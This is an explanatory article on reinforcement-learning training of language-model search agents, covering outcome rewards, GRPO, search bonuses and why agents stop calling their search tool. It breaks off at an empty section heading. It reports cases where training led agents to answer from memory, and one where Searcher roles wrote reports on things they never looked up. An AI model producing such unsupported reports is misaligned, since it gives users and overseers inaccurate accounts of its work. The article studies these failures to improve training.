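# Rewarding a search agent for calling its search tool: bonuses at the start of reinforcement learning

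## What is a search agent, and how is it trained with rewards?

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search tool while it reasons, read the results, and then answer. The tool may be a web search engine or, in much of the research, a program that looks up passages in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Many developers now train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest rule scores only the final answer. The model can then ignore the tool and answer from memory, and in some training runs it almost entirely stops searching, which is known as search collapse. One remedy is to reward the model early in training simply for making a search call, as the first training stage of R1-Searcher (March 2025) does.

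The problem is fairly new because older systems did not let the model choose whether to search. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software typically runs one search and gives the results to the model, which then writes its answer. A search agent decides whether to search, when to do so, and what query to use. Because training shapes these decisions, it can also make them worse.

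### One question, start to finish

The standard design comes from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). One of the paper's example questions is which city and state the singer behind the perfume "Curious" was born in. This is a two-hop question because answering it requires first finding out who the singer is and then looking up the birthplace.

The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags, any search query between a second pair, and its final answer between a third. The model first reasons that it needs to identify the singer, and writes the query "Curious fragrance information". When the closing search tag appears, the software stops the model, sends the query to the search tool, and pastes the retrieved text into the transcript between a fourth pair of tags. The text names Britney Spears. The model continues from the end of the transcript, searches for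 "Britney Spears birthplace", and gets a passage that mentions McComb, Mississippi. It then runs a third search, for McComb's location, and answers "McComb, Mississippi".

The loop ends when the model gives an answer or has used up its budget of four actions, which this example does exactly. If the model writes neither a usable query nor an answer, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink. One complete attempt, from the first token to the final answer and including any searches, is a rollout. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

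Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model checking its own work. They may be right, but the answer was already in the transcript by then, and we can't tell from the transcript alone whether the search was a check or a wasted call. For comparison, they also used reinforcement learning to train a model without a search tool. That model named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston".

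### Scoring the answer

A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right is an outcome reward. Two scores do most of this work, and both go back to the reading-comprehension dataset *SQuAD* (2016). Each ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi":

- Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the answer is identical to the reference after that clean-up and 0 otherwise, so "McComb Mississippi" scores 1 and "McComb" scores 0.
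- F1 measures word overlap, so "McComb" scores 0.67: all of its words are in the reference (precision 1), it covers half of the reference (recall ½), and F1 is 2 × 1 × ½ ÷ (1 + ½).

F1 gives partial credit, and *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has largely moved to it for training. But in that paper's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on F1 alone ended up worse than the same model trained on EM, even when both were tested on F1 (0.471 against 0.496, averaged over seven question sets). The model trained on F1 had drifted into giving no answer at all. An outcome reward cannot separate a missing answer from a wrong one, because both score zero. It also cannot separate a right answer recalled from memory from one found in a document, because both score 1.

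### From a reward to a change in the model

A language model writes by drawing one token at a time from a probability distribution. Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that nearly all of these systems use, adjusts those probabilities. It samples some rollouts and scores them. If a rollout did better than expected, training changes the model's weights slightly to make its tokens more likely; if it did worse, training makes them less likely. The method needs only the text and the score, so it works when rollouts include calls to a search engine, without computing how a small change in the query would have changed the documents.

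"Better than expected" requires a baseline. The amount by which a rollout beats or misses it is the advantage, and this sets how strongly training reinforces the rollout. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its predictions as the baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. It runs the same question several times and compares the rollouts with each other:

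Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, r is the list of rewards for all rollouts of the same question, and Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i. Suppose one of five rollouts of the perfume question is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Subtracting the mean, 0.2, gives the right rollout a positive value and the four wrong ones negative values. This compares each rollout only with other attempts at the same question, so a rollout doesn't get a higher advantage just because its question is easy. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.4, then gives advantages of +2 for the right rollout and −0.5 for each wrong one.

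The division puts all questions on a common scale, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it also makes advantages larger when nearly all the rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong. If two of the five had been right, each of those two would have received only about +1.2. If all five get the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

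In the outcome-reward form of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In the perfume example, the query that found Britney Spears and the unnecessary third query would get equal credit. Because the reward doesn't show which search helped, training can favor useful searches only if they appear more often in successful rollouts, averaged over many rollouts.

Search agents need one further adjustment because much of the text in their rollouts is retrieved from Wikipedia, not written by the model. Without this adjustment, the algorithm would train the model to produce the retrieved passages when a rollout went well and to avoid them when it went badly. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens. The model still reads them, but the training loss (the quantity that the weight updates minimise) averages only over tokens that the model generated. Masking raised average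 EM from 0.343 to 0.431 on their 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.262 to 0.303 on a 3-billion-parameter model. According to Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, masking is now part of the common recipe.

### Search-R1: reward the answer and nothing else

Search-R1 rewards the model only for an exact match (EM) on the final answer, not for searching, finding a good document or using the tags correctly. The prompt tells the model that it can search if it lacks some knowledge and answer directly if it doesn't. Jin and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt neutral to see what training would produce if the prompt didn't steer the model.

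They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters for 500 steps. Each search query returned the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They used both "base" models, which have only learned to continue text, and "instruct" models, which have also learned to follow instructions. PPO was the default algorithm. They also tried GRPO, with five rollouts per question. It learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps. Xu and colleagues also rank GRPO as the least stable of the three algorithms they compared. This instability matters here because much of the later work on search agents uses GRPO.

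The training questions came from NQ (Natural Questions), where one look-up is usually enough, and from HotpotQA, a set of 113,000 questions designed to require several Wikipedia documents (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Tests often use three other multi-hop sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bamboogle and MuSiQue. MuSiQue questions take two to four steps, with each later step depending on an earlier one.

Trained with the bare reward, the 7-billion-parameter base model reached an average EM of 0.431 over seven question sets, against 0.304 for one-shot retrieval and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without a search tool. For about the first 100 steps, its responses got shorter and its reward barely rose. After that, it began to search frequently, and its reward climbed as it did. So a model can learn to search without a search bonus. Any argument for adding one has to come from runs that go less smoothly.

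### The cold-start problem

Those first 100 steps are the cold start, the opening phase of training when the model does not yet use the tool reliably. A base model often gets the tags wrong, and a query without proper tags never reaches the search engine. Even when a query gets through, the model gets no reward unless it reads the documents properly and answers correctly. If one rollout in a hundred contains a working search, only about 5% of GRPO groups of five will include such a rollout, and the other 95% will contain no evidence about whether searching helps.

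A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests how much this lowers accuracy. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added a reward for correct formatting. With PPO, this raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's average EM from 0.303 to 0.389, while the instruct version, which could already follow the prompt, gained less than 0.01. This is consistent with the base model having been held back by trouble producing valid search calls. The pattern does not hold in every setting, since the 7-billion-parameter base model gained almost nothing with PPO, though it gained 0.07 with GRPO.

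"Cold start" is also the name of a treatment for the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model with no search tool, uses "cold-start data" to mean the thousands of worked examples on which the developers fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning. The equivalent for search agents is fine-tuning on example search transcripts, and "supervised cold start" is a clearer name for this step. About half of the systems in the survey by Li and colleagues skip it. For the rest, it reportedly made early training steadier and learning faster, but the developers had to obtain the transcripts first.

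### What a search bonus is, and what it is not

A search bonus, or retrieval-invocation bonus, addresses the cold start through the reward instead. It adds an amount to a rollout's reward for making a search call, whatever the call returns. A penalty for not searching has much the same effect. To fix their F1 reward, Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from any rollout that never searched and another 0.1 from any rollout that gave no answer, and the model then overtook the one trained on EM. But they introduced both penalties together, and the problem they had diagnosed was missing answers, so the result is weak evidence that the search penalty helped.

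Three other reward terms are easy to confuse with a search bonus. A recall reward is given only if the retrieved text contains the correct answer, so it depends on what the search found. The follow-up by Jin and colleagues tested a version that added 0.1 when the retrieved documents contained the right answer but the model still got the question wrong, and saw no consistent gain. A format reward is given for well-formed tags, and a model can usually earn it without searching; *DeepSeek-R1* gives one to a model that has no search tool. A penalty on search count does the opposite of a search bonus, lowering the reward with each call so that the model searches only when it needs to.

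The table shows these rewards for three rollouts on the perfume question. Search-R1's developers printed the first and last, and the middle one is invented. All three are assumed to have well-formed tags.

| | No search, answers "Houston" | Searches for "perfume", finds nothing useful, answers "Houston" | Three searches, answers "McComb, Mississippi" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward (EM) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
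| Search bonus | not paid | paid | paid |
| Recall reward | not paid | not paid | paid |
| Format reward | paid | paid | paid |
| Penalty on search count | none | one call | three calls |

The search bonus is the only reward here that favours the middle rollout over the first. This makes it attractive in a cold start, because a model that never calls the search tool cannot learn what the tool is good for. The obvious worry is that a pointless search for "perfume" earns the same bonus as the query that found Britney Spears.

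## Do agents rewarded only for right answers stop searching?

A search bonus is useful only if the agent would otherwise search less. That sometimes happens, but most of the text search agents that researchers have measured kept searching. The clearest collapse in searching occurred in a team of agents rather than a single agent. Two more cases involve models with other tools, a video cropper and a knowledge graph, and in both, badly formed output explains part of the decline.

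### A team that stopped searching

*MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to play three roles. A Leader splits the question into subtasks, Searchers look things up and write reports, and an Answerer writes the final answer from the reports the Leader selects. The roles share weights, and a prompt sets the role for each call. The training questions came from NQ and HotpotQA, as in Search-R1, and the algorithm was GRPO with five rollouts per question.

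In the method that the paper recommends, the Searchers learn from a "teacher", a copy of the model that the researchers had already trained to search. For comparison, they also trained a version whose Searchers learned from exact match on the final answer instead. They followed that version on 1,000 fixed questions:

| Training step | Rollouts with no search (%) | EM (%) | Rollouts with a final answer (%) |
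|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 27.0 | 64.8 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 30.9 | 78.8 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 49.9 |
| 400 | 100.0 | 21.8 | 99.3 |
| 500 | 100.0 | 19.2 | 99.5 |

At step 300 the team searched on nearly every question, and by step 400 it searched on none. The last column suggests that performance began to decline earlier. Between steps 200 and 300, while the team was still searching, EM fell by five points and the share of rollouts that reached an answer dropped to half. About half of the answers at step 300 were right (26.0 out of 49.9). At step 400 nearly every rollout reached an answer, but only 22% of the answers were right. In effect, wrong answers had replaced unfinished rollouts. Both score zero, so EM fell by only about four points between steps 300 and 400.

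None of the 20,000 rollouts on the test set (5,000 questions, four attempts each) contained a search. The team still produced subtasks and reports in 99.5% of them, so the Searchers were writing reports on things they had not looked up. Average EM over seven question sets was 17.78%, compared with 38.68% for the full method. The same team scored 28.60% without any training, so this training made it less accurate.

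The collapse doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that the model already knew the answers. On test questions from NQ, one of the two training sets, the collapsed team scored 12.5% and the full method 42.3%, so searching would have helped.

This case may not generalise to agents rewarded only for right answers, because the Leader kept a small bonus for search activity throughout. The bonus did not prevent the collapse, but it went to the Leader, which hands out tasks, rather than to the Searchers, which decide whether to send a query. The result also comes from a single training run, and Sun and colleagues say they have not isolated which training choice caused it.

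When the researchers gave the Searchers no training signal of their own, the team scored 29.82%, about the same as with no training, so giving the Searchers the outcome reward was worse than giving them no reward. The researchers also compared their team with an ordinary single agent that used Search-R1's outcome reward on the same base model. It averaged 33.39% and scored 41.1% on NQ. The paper doesn't report how often this agent searched, but it almost certainly did, because a team built from the same model scored only 12.5% on NQ without searching. If so, neither the base model nor the outcome reward is enough on its own to cause a collapse.

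### Collapses with other tools

The fastest reported collapse in tool use occurred in video question answering rather than text search. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The model first gets an overview of up to 64 frames, and can then call a tool to look more closely at chosen stretches. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 97,000 examples, 30% of which contained tool calls, and then applied GRPO with rewards for accuracy and correct format. Tool use fell from 2.5 calls per rollout to zero by step 7, while training accuracy swung between 0.45 and 0.74. Yang and colleagues argue that the overview frames are enough to answer many of the questions, so rollouts that call the tool often earn no more than rollouts that skip it.

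But part of the fall may be a formatting problem. Training frameworks such as the one described in *VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) run only the calls they recognise. In ParaVT, the model often switched during training to a different tag from the one it had learned, and it left tags unclosed. A count of zero can therefore include calls that the model wrote but the software couldn't read.

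The measurements are also not entirely consistent. In a separate tally, Yang and colleagues found a well-formed call in 47.4% of sampled rollouts before reinforcement learning and in 18.2% at step 9, a steep fall but not to zero.

The training curve is also an unreliable guide to tool use in testing, because a model that rarely calls its tool in training may still call it on nearly every test question. During training, the software samples tokens with some randomness, while in these tests it always took the most probable token. The final ParaVT model, which came from a modified recipe, averaged only 0.21 calls per rollout in training but used the tool on at least 99.6% of questions in every benchmark where the researchers counted. For the run that collapsed, the paper gives test scores but no test-time call counts. Those scores were all within 1.3 points of the scores before reinforcement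 learning, which could mean that the tool had never helped much or that the model still used it when tested.

In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions from Freebase, a database that stores facts as links between entities. The model had four commands for following these links. The results lacked most of what makes a web search readable. Entities had codes such as "m.0d3k14" instead of names, and a failed look-up returned an empty list with no explanation.

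After fine-tuning on 5,000 constructed examples, the model made almost five tool calls per question but scored only 0.1% on exact match (EM). The researchers then tried two outcome rewards, one mixing EM and F1 and one using EM alone with Search-R1's settings. After both runs, the model produced no validly formatted output on any of the 3,531 test questions. In the EM-only run, tool calls also fell to zero. The right answer still appeared somewhere in the text for 36% of the questions, so the model could produce many answers from memory, but they earned no reward without the expected format.

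This is an extreme case of the cold-start problem. If sampled rollouts succeeded as rarely as that 0.1%, only about one in 125 groups of eight would contain a right answer. The result shows what an outcome reward does from a very poor start, so it isn't evidence of a working search agent giving up on search.

The collapse in the paper's title happened under a different reward, given when the model's answer quoted something the tool had returned. The share of questions the model answered correctly with a retrieved entity rose from 3.8% to 9.6% over 250 steps. Within the next 50 steps, EM fell from 39.5% to zero and calls fell from three per question to one. EM also reached zero by step 300 in all four repetitions of the run. The model still made one call per question, so this was not search collapse either.

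In one of Sun and Kazakov's runs, the model almost entirely stopped using the tool, even though they rewarded it for doing so. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B base on example transcripts, then used a reward with three quarters of its weight on tool use and one quarter on the answer. The share of questions on which the model used the tool fell from 44.4% before reinforcement learning to 0.1% by step 50. Exact-match accuracy rose from 28.4% to 34.5% by step 100, so the model got better at answering from memory. With the same recipe, the Qwen model still made three calls per question at step 500.

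### Agents that keep searching

The evidence looks different for single agents with an ordinary text search tool. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the Search-R1 developers' released model, trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. It searched on every question in seven question sets.

The paper gives this agent a "search-decision F1" of 0. This F1 measures decisions, not word overlap, and counts a hit only when the agent correctly declines to search, so an agent that always searches scores 0 however useful its searches are. Lin and colleagues judged whether a search was necessary by asking the same model to answer without the tool and checking the result. By this test, the agent could have skipped the search on 27.6% of questions and needed it on the other 72.4%. If this agent has a problem, it is searching too much rather than too little. A version the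 researchers trained themselves also scored close to 0.

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, give the widest set of measurements. They trained agents with an EM reward on 9,000 multi-hop questions, allowing up to four searches per question, and tested them on five question sets. They varied the model and the tool-call format, using either Search-R1's tags or Hermes, a JSON format that the Qwen instruct models had already learned.

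| Model | Tool-call format | Average EM (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hermes | 49.5 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hermes | 45.2 | 2.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | Search-R1 tags | 42.4 | 2.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 tags | 39.6 | 2.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Search-R1 tags | 45.5 | 1.99 |

These results show no sign of a collapse in searching, although an average can include some questions with no searches. When the researchers raised the limit to 32 searches, the EM-trained Qwen3-8B agent increased its searches to about eight per question. But its accuracy was about 5% higher when training and testing both allowed only four searches.

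Training with an outcome reward kept the Qwen3-8B agent searching and made its searches more varied, but it didn't make each search better at finding evidence. On 2,000 further questions, Zhao and colleagues compared the trained agent's queries with queries that the untrained model wrote from the same search history. The trained agent's queries found 37.2% of the supporting documents, while the untrained model's found 41.7%. Of the documents the trained agent retrieved, 4.2% had already turned up in earlier steps, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model.

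### How many searches go wrong

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, looked for this kind of partial failure. They trained Qwen2.5 instruct models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO and an exact-match (EM) reward, using a set-up close to Search-R1's. They checked every test rollout for three faults: no search at all, a repeated query, and an invalid search, meaning broken tags or an empty query. The 3-billion-parameter agent had at least one of these faults in 23.4% of its rollouts.

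| | 3B, with a fault | 3B, no fault | 7B, with a fault | 7B, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text contains the answer (%) | 43.2 | 64.5 | 37.4 | 67.9 |
| EM (%) | 19.8 | 52.0 | 17.4 | 56.9 |

The smaller agent's retrieval figures are consistent with its overall rate of 59.5%, but its EM figures don't match its overall EM. Weighting 19.8 and 52.0 by each group's share of rollouts gives about 44.5%, while the paper reports 36.0%. The direction of the EM gap between the two groups is probably right, but its exact size is doubtful.

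The paper's text doesn't report what share of rollouts never searched, but its numbers imply an upper limit. A rollout with no search retrieves nothing, so it can't be among the 43.2% of faulty rollouts that retrieved the answer. At most 56.8% of faulty rollouts, or about 13% of all rollouts, can therefore have skipped searching. For the larger agent, the published figures imply that about 11% of rollouts were faulty and at most 7% never searched. Most rollouts therefore searched, even under an EM reward and with a prompt that lets the model answer directly.

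Wang and colleagues take the gap between faulty and clean rollouts as evidence that an EM reward fails to teach good searching. They may be right, but the comparison can't show that the faults caused the wrong answers, because a hard question makes a failed search, a repeated query and a wrong answer all more likely. The faults also don't explain most failures to retrieve the answer. Among rollouts that failed to retrieve it, about two thirds of the smaller agent's and four fifths of the larger agent's had none of the three faults.

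### What separates the cases

The choice of base model could explain why some agents stop searching and others don't. Zhao and colleagues compared three models in a controlled test and found little difference: with Search-R1's tags, the models made 2.13, 2.11 and 1.99 searches per question. But all three are Qwen models. Less controlled comparisons show larger differences. Llama stopped using the knowledge-graph tool and Qwen did not, but the Llama was a base model and the Qwen an instruct model, so the difference could come from earlier training as much as from the model family. In the video study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made no tool calls in 520 steps, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B made many at first and then stopped. Yang and colleagues suspect that the newer model started with a stronger tendency to call tools, but they note that the two models also differ in other ways.

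More practice with the tool before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep using it either. When Yang and colleagues added more examples with tool calls to the fine-tuning data, the starting model improved, but reinforcement learning from it then produced no tool calls.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of tool formats and found a clear effect on accuracy. Moving from Search-R1's tags to Hermes raised EM by 7.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The number of searches fell somewhat for Qwen3-8B and hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The base model couldn't write Hermes's structured calls reliably, and training it with that format failed completely in all three ways the researchers tried. Together with the knowledge-graph result, this suggests that format matters most at the cold start, where it determines whether the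 model can make calls that the software will run. There is little sign that format makes a working agent stop searching later.

The prompt does not seem to decide whether agents keep searching, though none of these studies varied the prompt alone. Search-R1's prompt is neutral, and the released agent searches every time. The Searchers in *MultiAgent-OPD* stopped searching even though their prompt tells the model that it is a search agent and should search iteratively.

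Question difficulty, or more exactly how often the model can answer without its tool, has the best theoretical case. Only the video study, of those covered here, changed it deliberately. Yang and colleagues varied the number of overview frames at random between 4 and 64, so that some questions became hard to answer from the overview alone. With this change and no extra help with formatting, the average over training rose from 0.02 tool calls per rollout to 1.36. Harder questions may not be enough on their own, though. The full recipe also rewards well-formed tool calls, and when the researchers removed that reward, the average fell from 0.21 to 0.04 even though the number of frames still varied.

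For text search, question difficulty can't explain the whole pattern, because the agent whose searching collapsed and the Search-R1 agent that always searches were trained on the same two question sets. Rewarding some guesses doesn't necessarily make an agent stop searching either. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual Wikipedia copy lacked the supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. On 866 of these, the EM-trained agent was right in some rollouts and wrong in others, and the right answers were probably often guesses from memory. Close to a tenth of the training set could therefore reward guesses over failed searches. Zhao and colleagues found that the missing documents affected accuracy by 2 to 6 points across the four training methods they compared, but they didn't measure the effect on how often the agents searched.

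The length of training could matter more than any of these factors, and it weakens the reassuring results. One pass through 9,000 questions in batches of 32 takes about 280 steps, so the runs in which Zhao and colleagues counted searches ended before the step at which the agents in *MultiAgent-OPD* collapsed. Wang and colleagues tested the last checkpoint "before collapse", so their audit leaves out whatever happened afterwards. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained for about 700 steps, and when they reused a set of 9,000 or 15,000 questions several times, at least one of their four methods collapsed in the second half of training. Their curves for those runs show accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the agents had also stopped searching.

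## Why does searching die out when only the answer is rewarded?

Under an outcome reward, training makes searching more common if rollouts that search score better than other rollouts of the same question, and less common if they score worse. Several things can make searching score worse or prevent the comparison. Researchers have measured parts of this process, but often with tools other than search, and none of the experiments below isolates the cause of a search collapse in a single text search agent.

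### Too few trials

GRPO can learn whether searching helps only from groups in which some rollouts search. Suppose a model searches in 2% of its rollouts and the software samples a group of 16 rollouts per question. About 28% of groups (1 − 0.98¹⁶) will contain at least one search. If only one search in five leads to a right answer, about 6% of groups will contain a successful search.

This explanation rests on arithmetic rather than an experimental finding, and it accounts for slow learning better than for decline. Training can even strongly reinforce a rare search that works. If the search produces the only right answer among 16 rollouts, its advantage is about +3.9. Training will reduce searching only if something else makes searching score badly.

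Desktop agents, which can either click through a screen or call tools, provide some evidence that scarce trials matter. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes training with eight rollouts per task, each up to 50 steps long, and attributes the weakness of outcome-only training to an overly sparse signal. If the starting model never makes a successful call to one of the harder tools, no update can reinforce such a call.

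For text agents, the best evidence is a test in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Lowering the sampling temperature during training from 1.0 to 0.6, which makes rollouts less varied, reduced average F1 on multi-hop questions from 0.650 to 0.592. Less exploration therefore hurt accuracy, but the test doesn't show how the search rate changed. In a separate comparison, the agent trained without a supervised cold start learned slowly, but its tool use didn't collapse. It made more tool calls as training went on, though it never caught up with the agent that had first learned from examples with many tool calls.

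### Early clumsiness

A simple model shows how searching can decline. In each rollout, the agent either searches, with probability p and accuracy aₛ, or answers from memory, with accuracy aₘ. Its expected reward is p·aₛ + (1 − p)·aₘ. Training doesn't set p directly but adjusts a preference for searching, θ, where p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of the expected reward with respect to this preference is:

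p(1 − p)(aₛ − aₘ)

The gradient's sign depends on how accurate searching is now, not on how accurate it could become. Suppose aₘ is 0.30. At first the agent writes poor queries and misreads the results, so aₛ is only 0.20, but practice would raise it to 0.50. At p = 0.5, the gradient starts at −0.025, so training discourages searching, even though the gradient would be +0.05 for a practised agent.

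Whether the agent gets that practice depends on how often it searches at the start. The table follows two invented agents. It assumes that each training step changes θ by exactly the gradient, and that search accuracy rises linearly, reaching 0.50 after the equivalent of 300 steps in which every rollout searches.

| Training step | Agent A: rollouts that search (%) | Agent A: search accuracy | Agent B: rollouts that search (%) | Agent B: search accuracy |
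|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.20 | 90 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.23 | 83 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 9 | 0.24 | 87 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.26 | 98 | 0.50 |

Agent B gets past 0.30 after about 117 steps and recovers. Agent A would need about 2,350 steps, because it practises less and less. Searching would eventually have been the better choice for both. This is only an illustration that leaves out sampling noise and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the smooth version, p never quite reaches zero, but with a few hundred rollouts per step, most steps contain no search once p is small enough.

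*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) measures the initial handicap in small models that solve maths problems with a Python tool rather than a search tool. Before any training, prompting a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use the tool cut its average accuracy from 21.0% to 5.5%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 31.6% to 20.2%.

In text search, by contrast, searching can help even before training. Zeng and colleagues report that an untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 0.189 from memory and 0.375 with a prompted search procedure. Searching also helped the team in Sun and colleagues' experiment, which scored 27.1% on HotpotQA before training, when it could still search, and 16.8% after its searching collapsed. The drop on NQ was larger. Early clumsiness with search is therefore a poor explanation for this collapse, the clearest in text search. That explanation is more plausible for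 a base model that can't yet write a valid query, but this is an inference, since none of these studies varied initial skill and then tracked the search rate.

### Questions the model can already answer

The more training questions the model can answer from memory, the higher aₘ is. These easy questions discourage searching only if a search sometimes makes the model miss a question it would otherwise have gotten right, for example by bringing in a misleading passage. If the agent gets a question right either way, rollouts with and without a search earn the same reward, so the reward favors neither.

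Small losses from searching on questions the model can already answer can outweigh the gains on questions it can't. Suppose that on 80% of the questions, the model scores 0.90 from memory and 0.85 when it searches. On the other 20%, it scores zero from memory and 0.15 when it searches. The average gap is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.15 = −0.01, so training slightly discourages searching, even though the model can score on a fifth of the questions only by searching. This calculation assumes the model has a single preference for all questions. A real model can learn to search on some questions and not on others, which would weaken the effect.

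The share of easy questions can also grow during training. *SAAS* (2026) points out that a question may need a search at first but become answerable from memory as the model improves. Its method for reducing unnecessary searches therefore keeps checking whether questions still need one, by running some rollouts with search disabled and others with it enabled. Li and colleagues say that training questions must be hard to answer from memory.

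Some image agents skip their tools when only the answer is rewarded. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that could zoom in on or rotate an image often guessed from the original picture instead. *ToolVision* (2026), also on image tools, warns that rewarding only the outcome discourages models from exploring with tools. To counter this, it samples answers with and without tools, and gives extra reward for successful tool use only on questions where right answers tend to come with tool use and are rare without it.

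Other experiments had the opposite result. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) trained a model that can search for images and text. Removing either the balancing of the training data or the penalty for searching raised the share of rollouts that searched to nearly 100%. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that an outcome-only reward increased tool calls on maths problems, most quickly in smaller models. The two-choice model allows either result. If using the tool improves accuracy on average, training encourages it, and an outcome reward does not penalize unnecessary calls. The effect of easy questions on a text search agent therefore remains mostly an inference.

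### Shared credit

GRPO gives every token in a rollout equal credit, so when a rollout fails, it penalises even a query that found the right document. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens to text search agents. It counted a penalised step as probably correct if every document the step retrieved had also turned up in a successful rollout of the same question. By this test, 43.97% of the penalised steps of a Qwen2.5-7B agent were probably correct. The test is rough, because successful rollouts retrieve useless documents too.

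Misplaced penalties don't automatically make an agent search less. Good queries also appear in successful rollouts, which reinforce them, so what matters is the balance. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* works out when the balance is negative. It analyses a variant of GRPO that computes the mean and standard deviation of rewards over turns rather than rollouts. Added up over the tokens that make up tool calls, the credit is:

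C = (Mσ/N)(m⁺ − m⁻)

M is the number of turns in the group, N is the number of tokens the model wrote, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The average number of tool-call tokens per turn is m⁺ in right rollouts and m⁻ in wrong ones. Since M, σ and N are positive, the total is negative whenever wrong rollouts average more tool-call tokens per turn than right ones, even if most rollouts are right.

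In an invented group of four rollouts, three make one 50-token tool call each and then answer correctly. The fourth makes three 100-token calls and then answers wrongly. The right rollouts average 25 tool-call tokens per turn, and the wrong one averages 75. Each tool-call token gets an advantage of +0.82 in a right rollout and −1.22 in the wrong one. These advantages sum to about −245 over all tool-call tokens, although every right rollout used the tool.

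Retries can produce this pattern. In the main training run that the paper analyses, a 3-billion-parameter model made another call in the next turn 89% of the time if its first call had failed, and 12% of the time if it had succeeded. Wrong rollouts came to contain more calls, and longer rollouts carried more weight because the training loss averaged over tokens. The total credit for tool calls was negative in 80.8% of the 500 training batches. If each rollout had carried equal weight, it would have been negative in only 8.2%.

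But this run kept using the tool. The share of rollouts with a call averaged 67.8% over the first 200 steps and 72.1% over the next 300. The share of calls that ran successfully, however, fell from 69.4% to 48.4%. A negative total doesn't have to reduce tool use, because penalising one call makes the alternatives at that point more likely, and the most likely alternative may be a different call.

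The paper's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts:

- If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens for a question is negative, TACA raises them all by the same amount until the average is zero.
- It compares the average reward of rollouts that used the tool with that of rollouts that answered directly, and adjusts the tokens that begin a call or an answer in favour of the better choice. This is in effect an estimate of aₛ − aₘ for each question.
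- It stores calls from successful rollouts and continues to train the model to reproduce them.

Over the first 100 training steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 75.76% of TACA's rollouts used the tool, compared with 1.49% for ReTool, an earlier method for training models to use a code tool. Training accuracy was almost the same, at 48.1% for TACA and 49.2% for ReTool, but average test accuracy was 33.2% for TACA and 28.6% for ReTool.

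The large gap in tool use doesn't show that negative credit was the cause, because TACA changes several things at once and the detailed credit measurements come from a different run. Removing any one part of TACA lowered test accuracy by 2.7 to 3.0 points, but the paper doesn't give tool-use rates for those versions. ReTool's decline is also consistent with early clumsiness with the tool, since the same model's accuracy had fallen to 5.5% when it was prompted to use the tool.

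*EG-GRPO* (2026) provides more direct evidence for search agents. The average number of tool calls fell sharply under ordinary GRPO, and more gradually when individual steps got credit based on the evidence they found. This supports the shared-credit explanation, though the agent also learns what to look for from the extra signal, which may itself have slowed the decline.

However, more detailed credit doesn't always lead to more searching. Zhao and colleagues found that GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same state, led to fewer searches than Search-R1's shared credit. IGPO, which rewards a step for making the right answer more probable, led to more. The effect on searching seems to depend on what the step-level signal rewards as well as how finely it assigns credit.

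### Running out of turns

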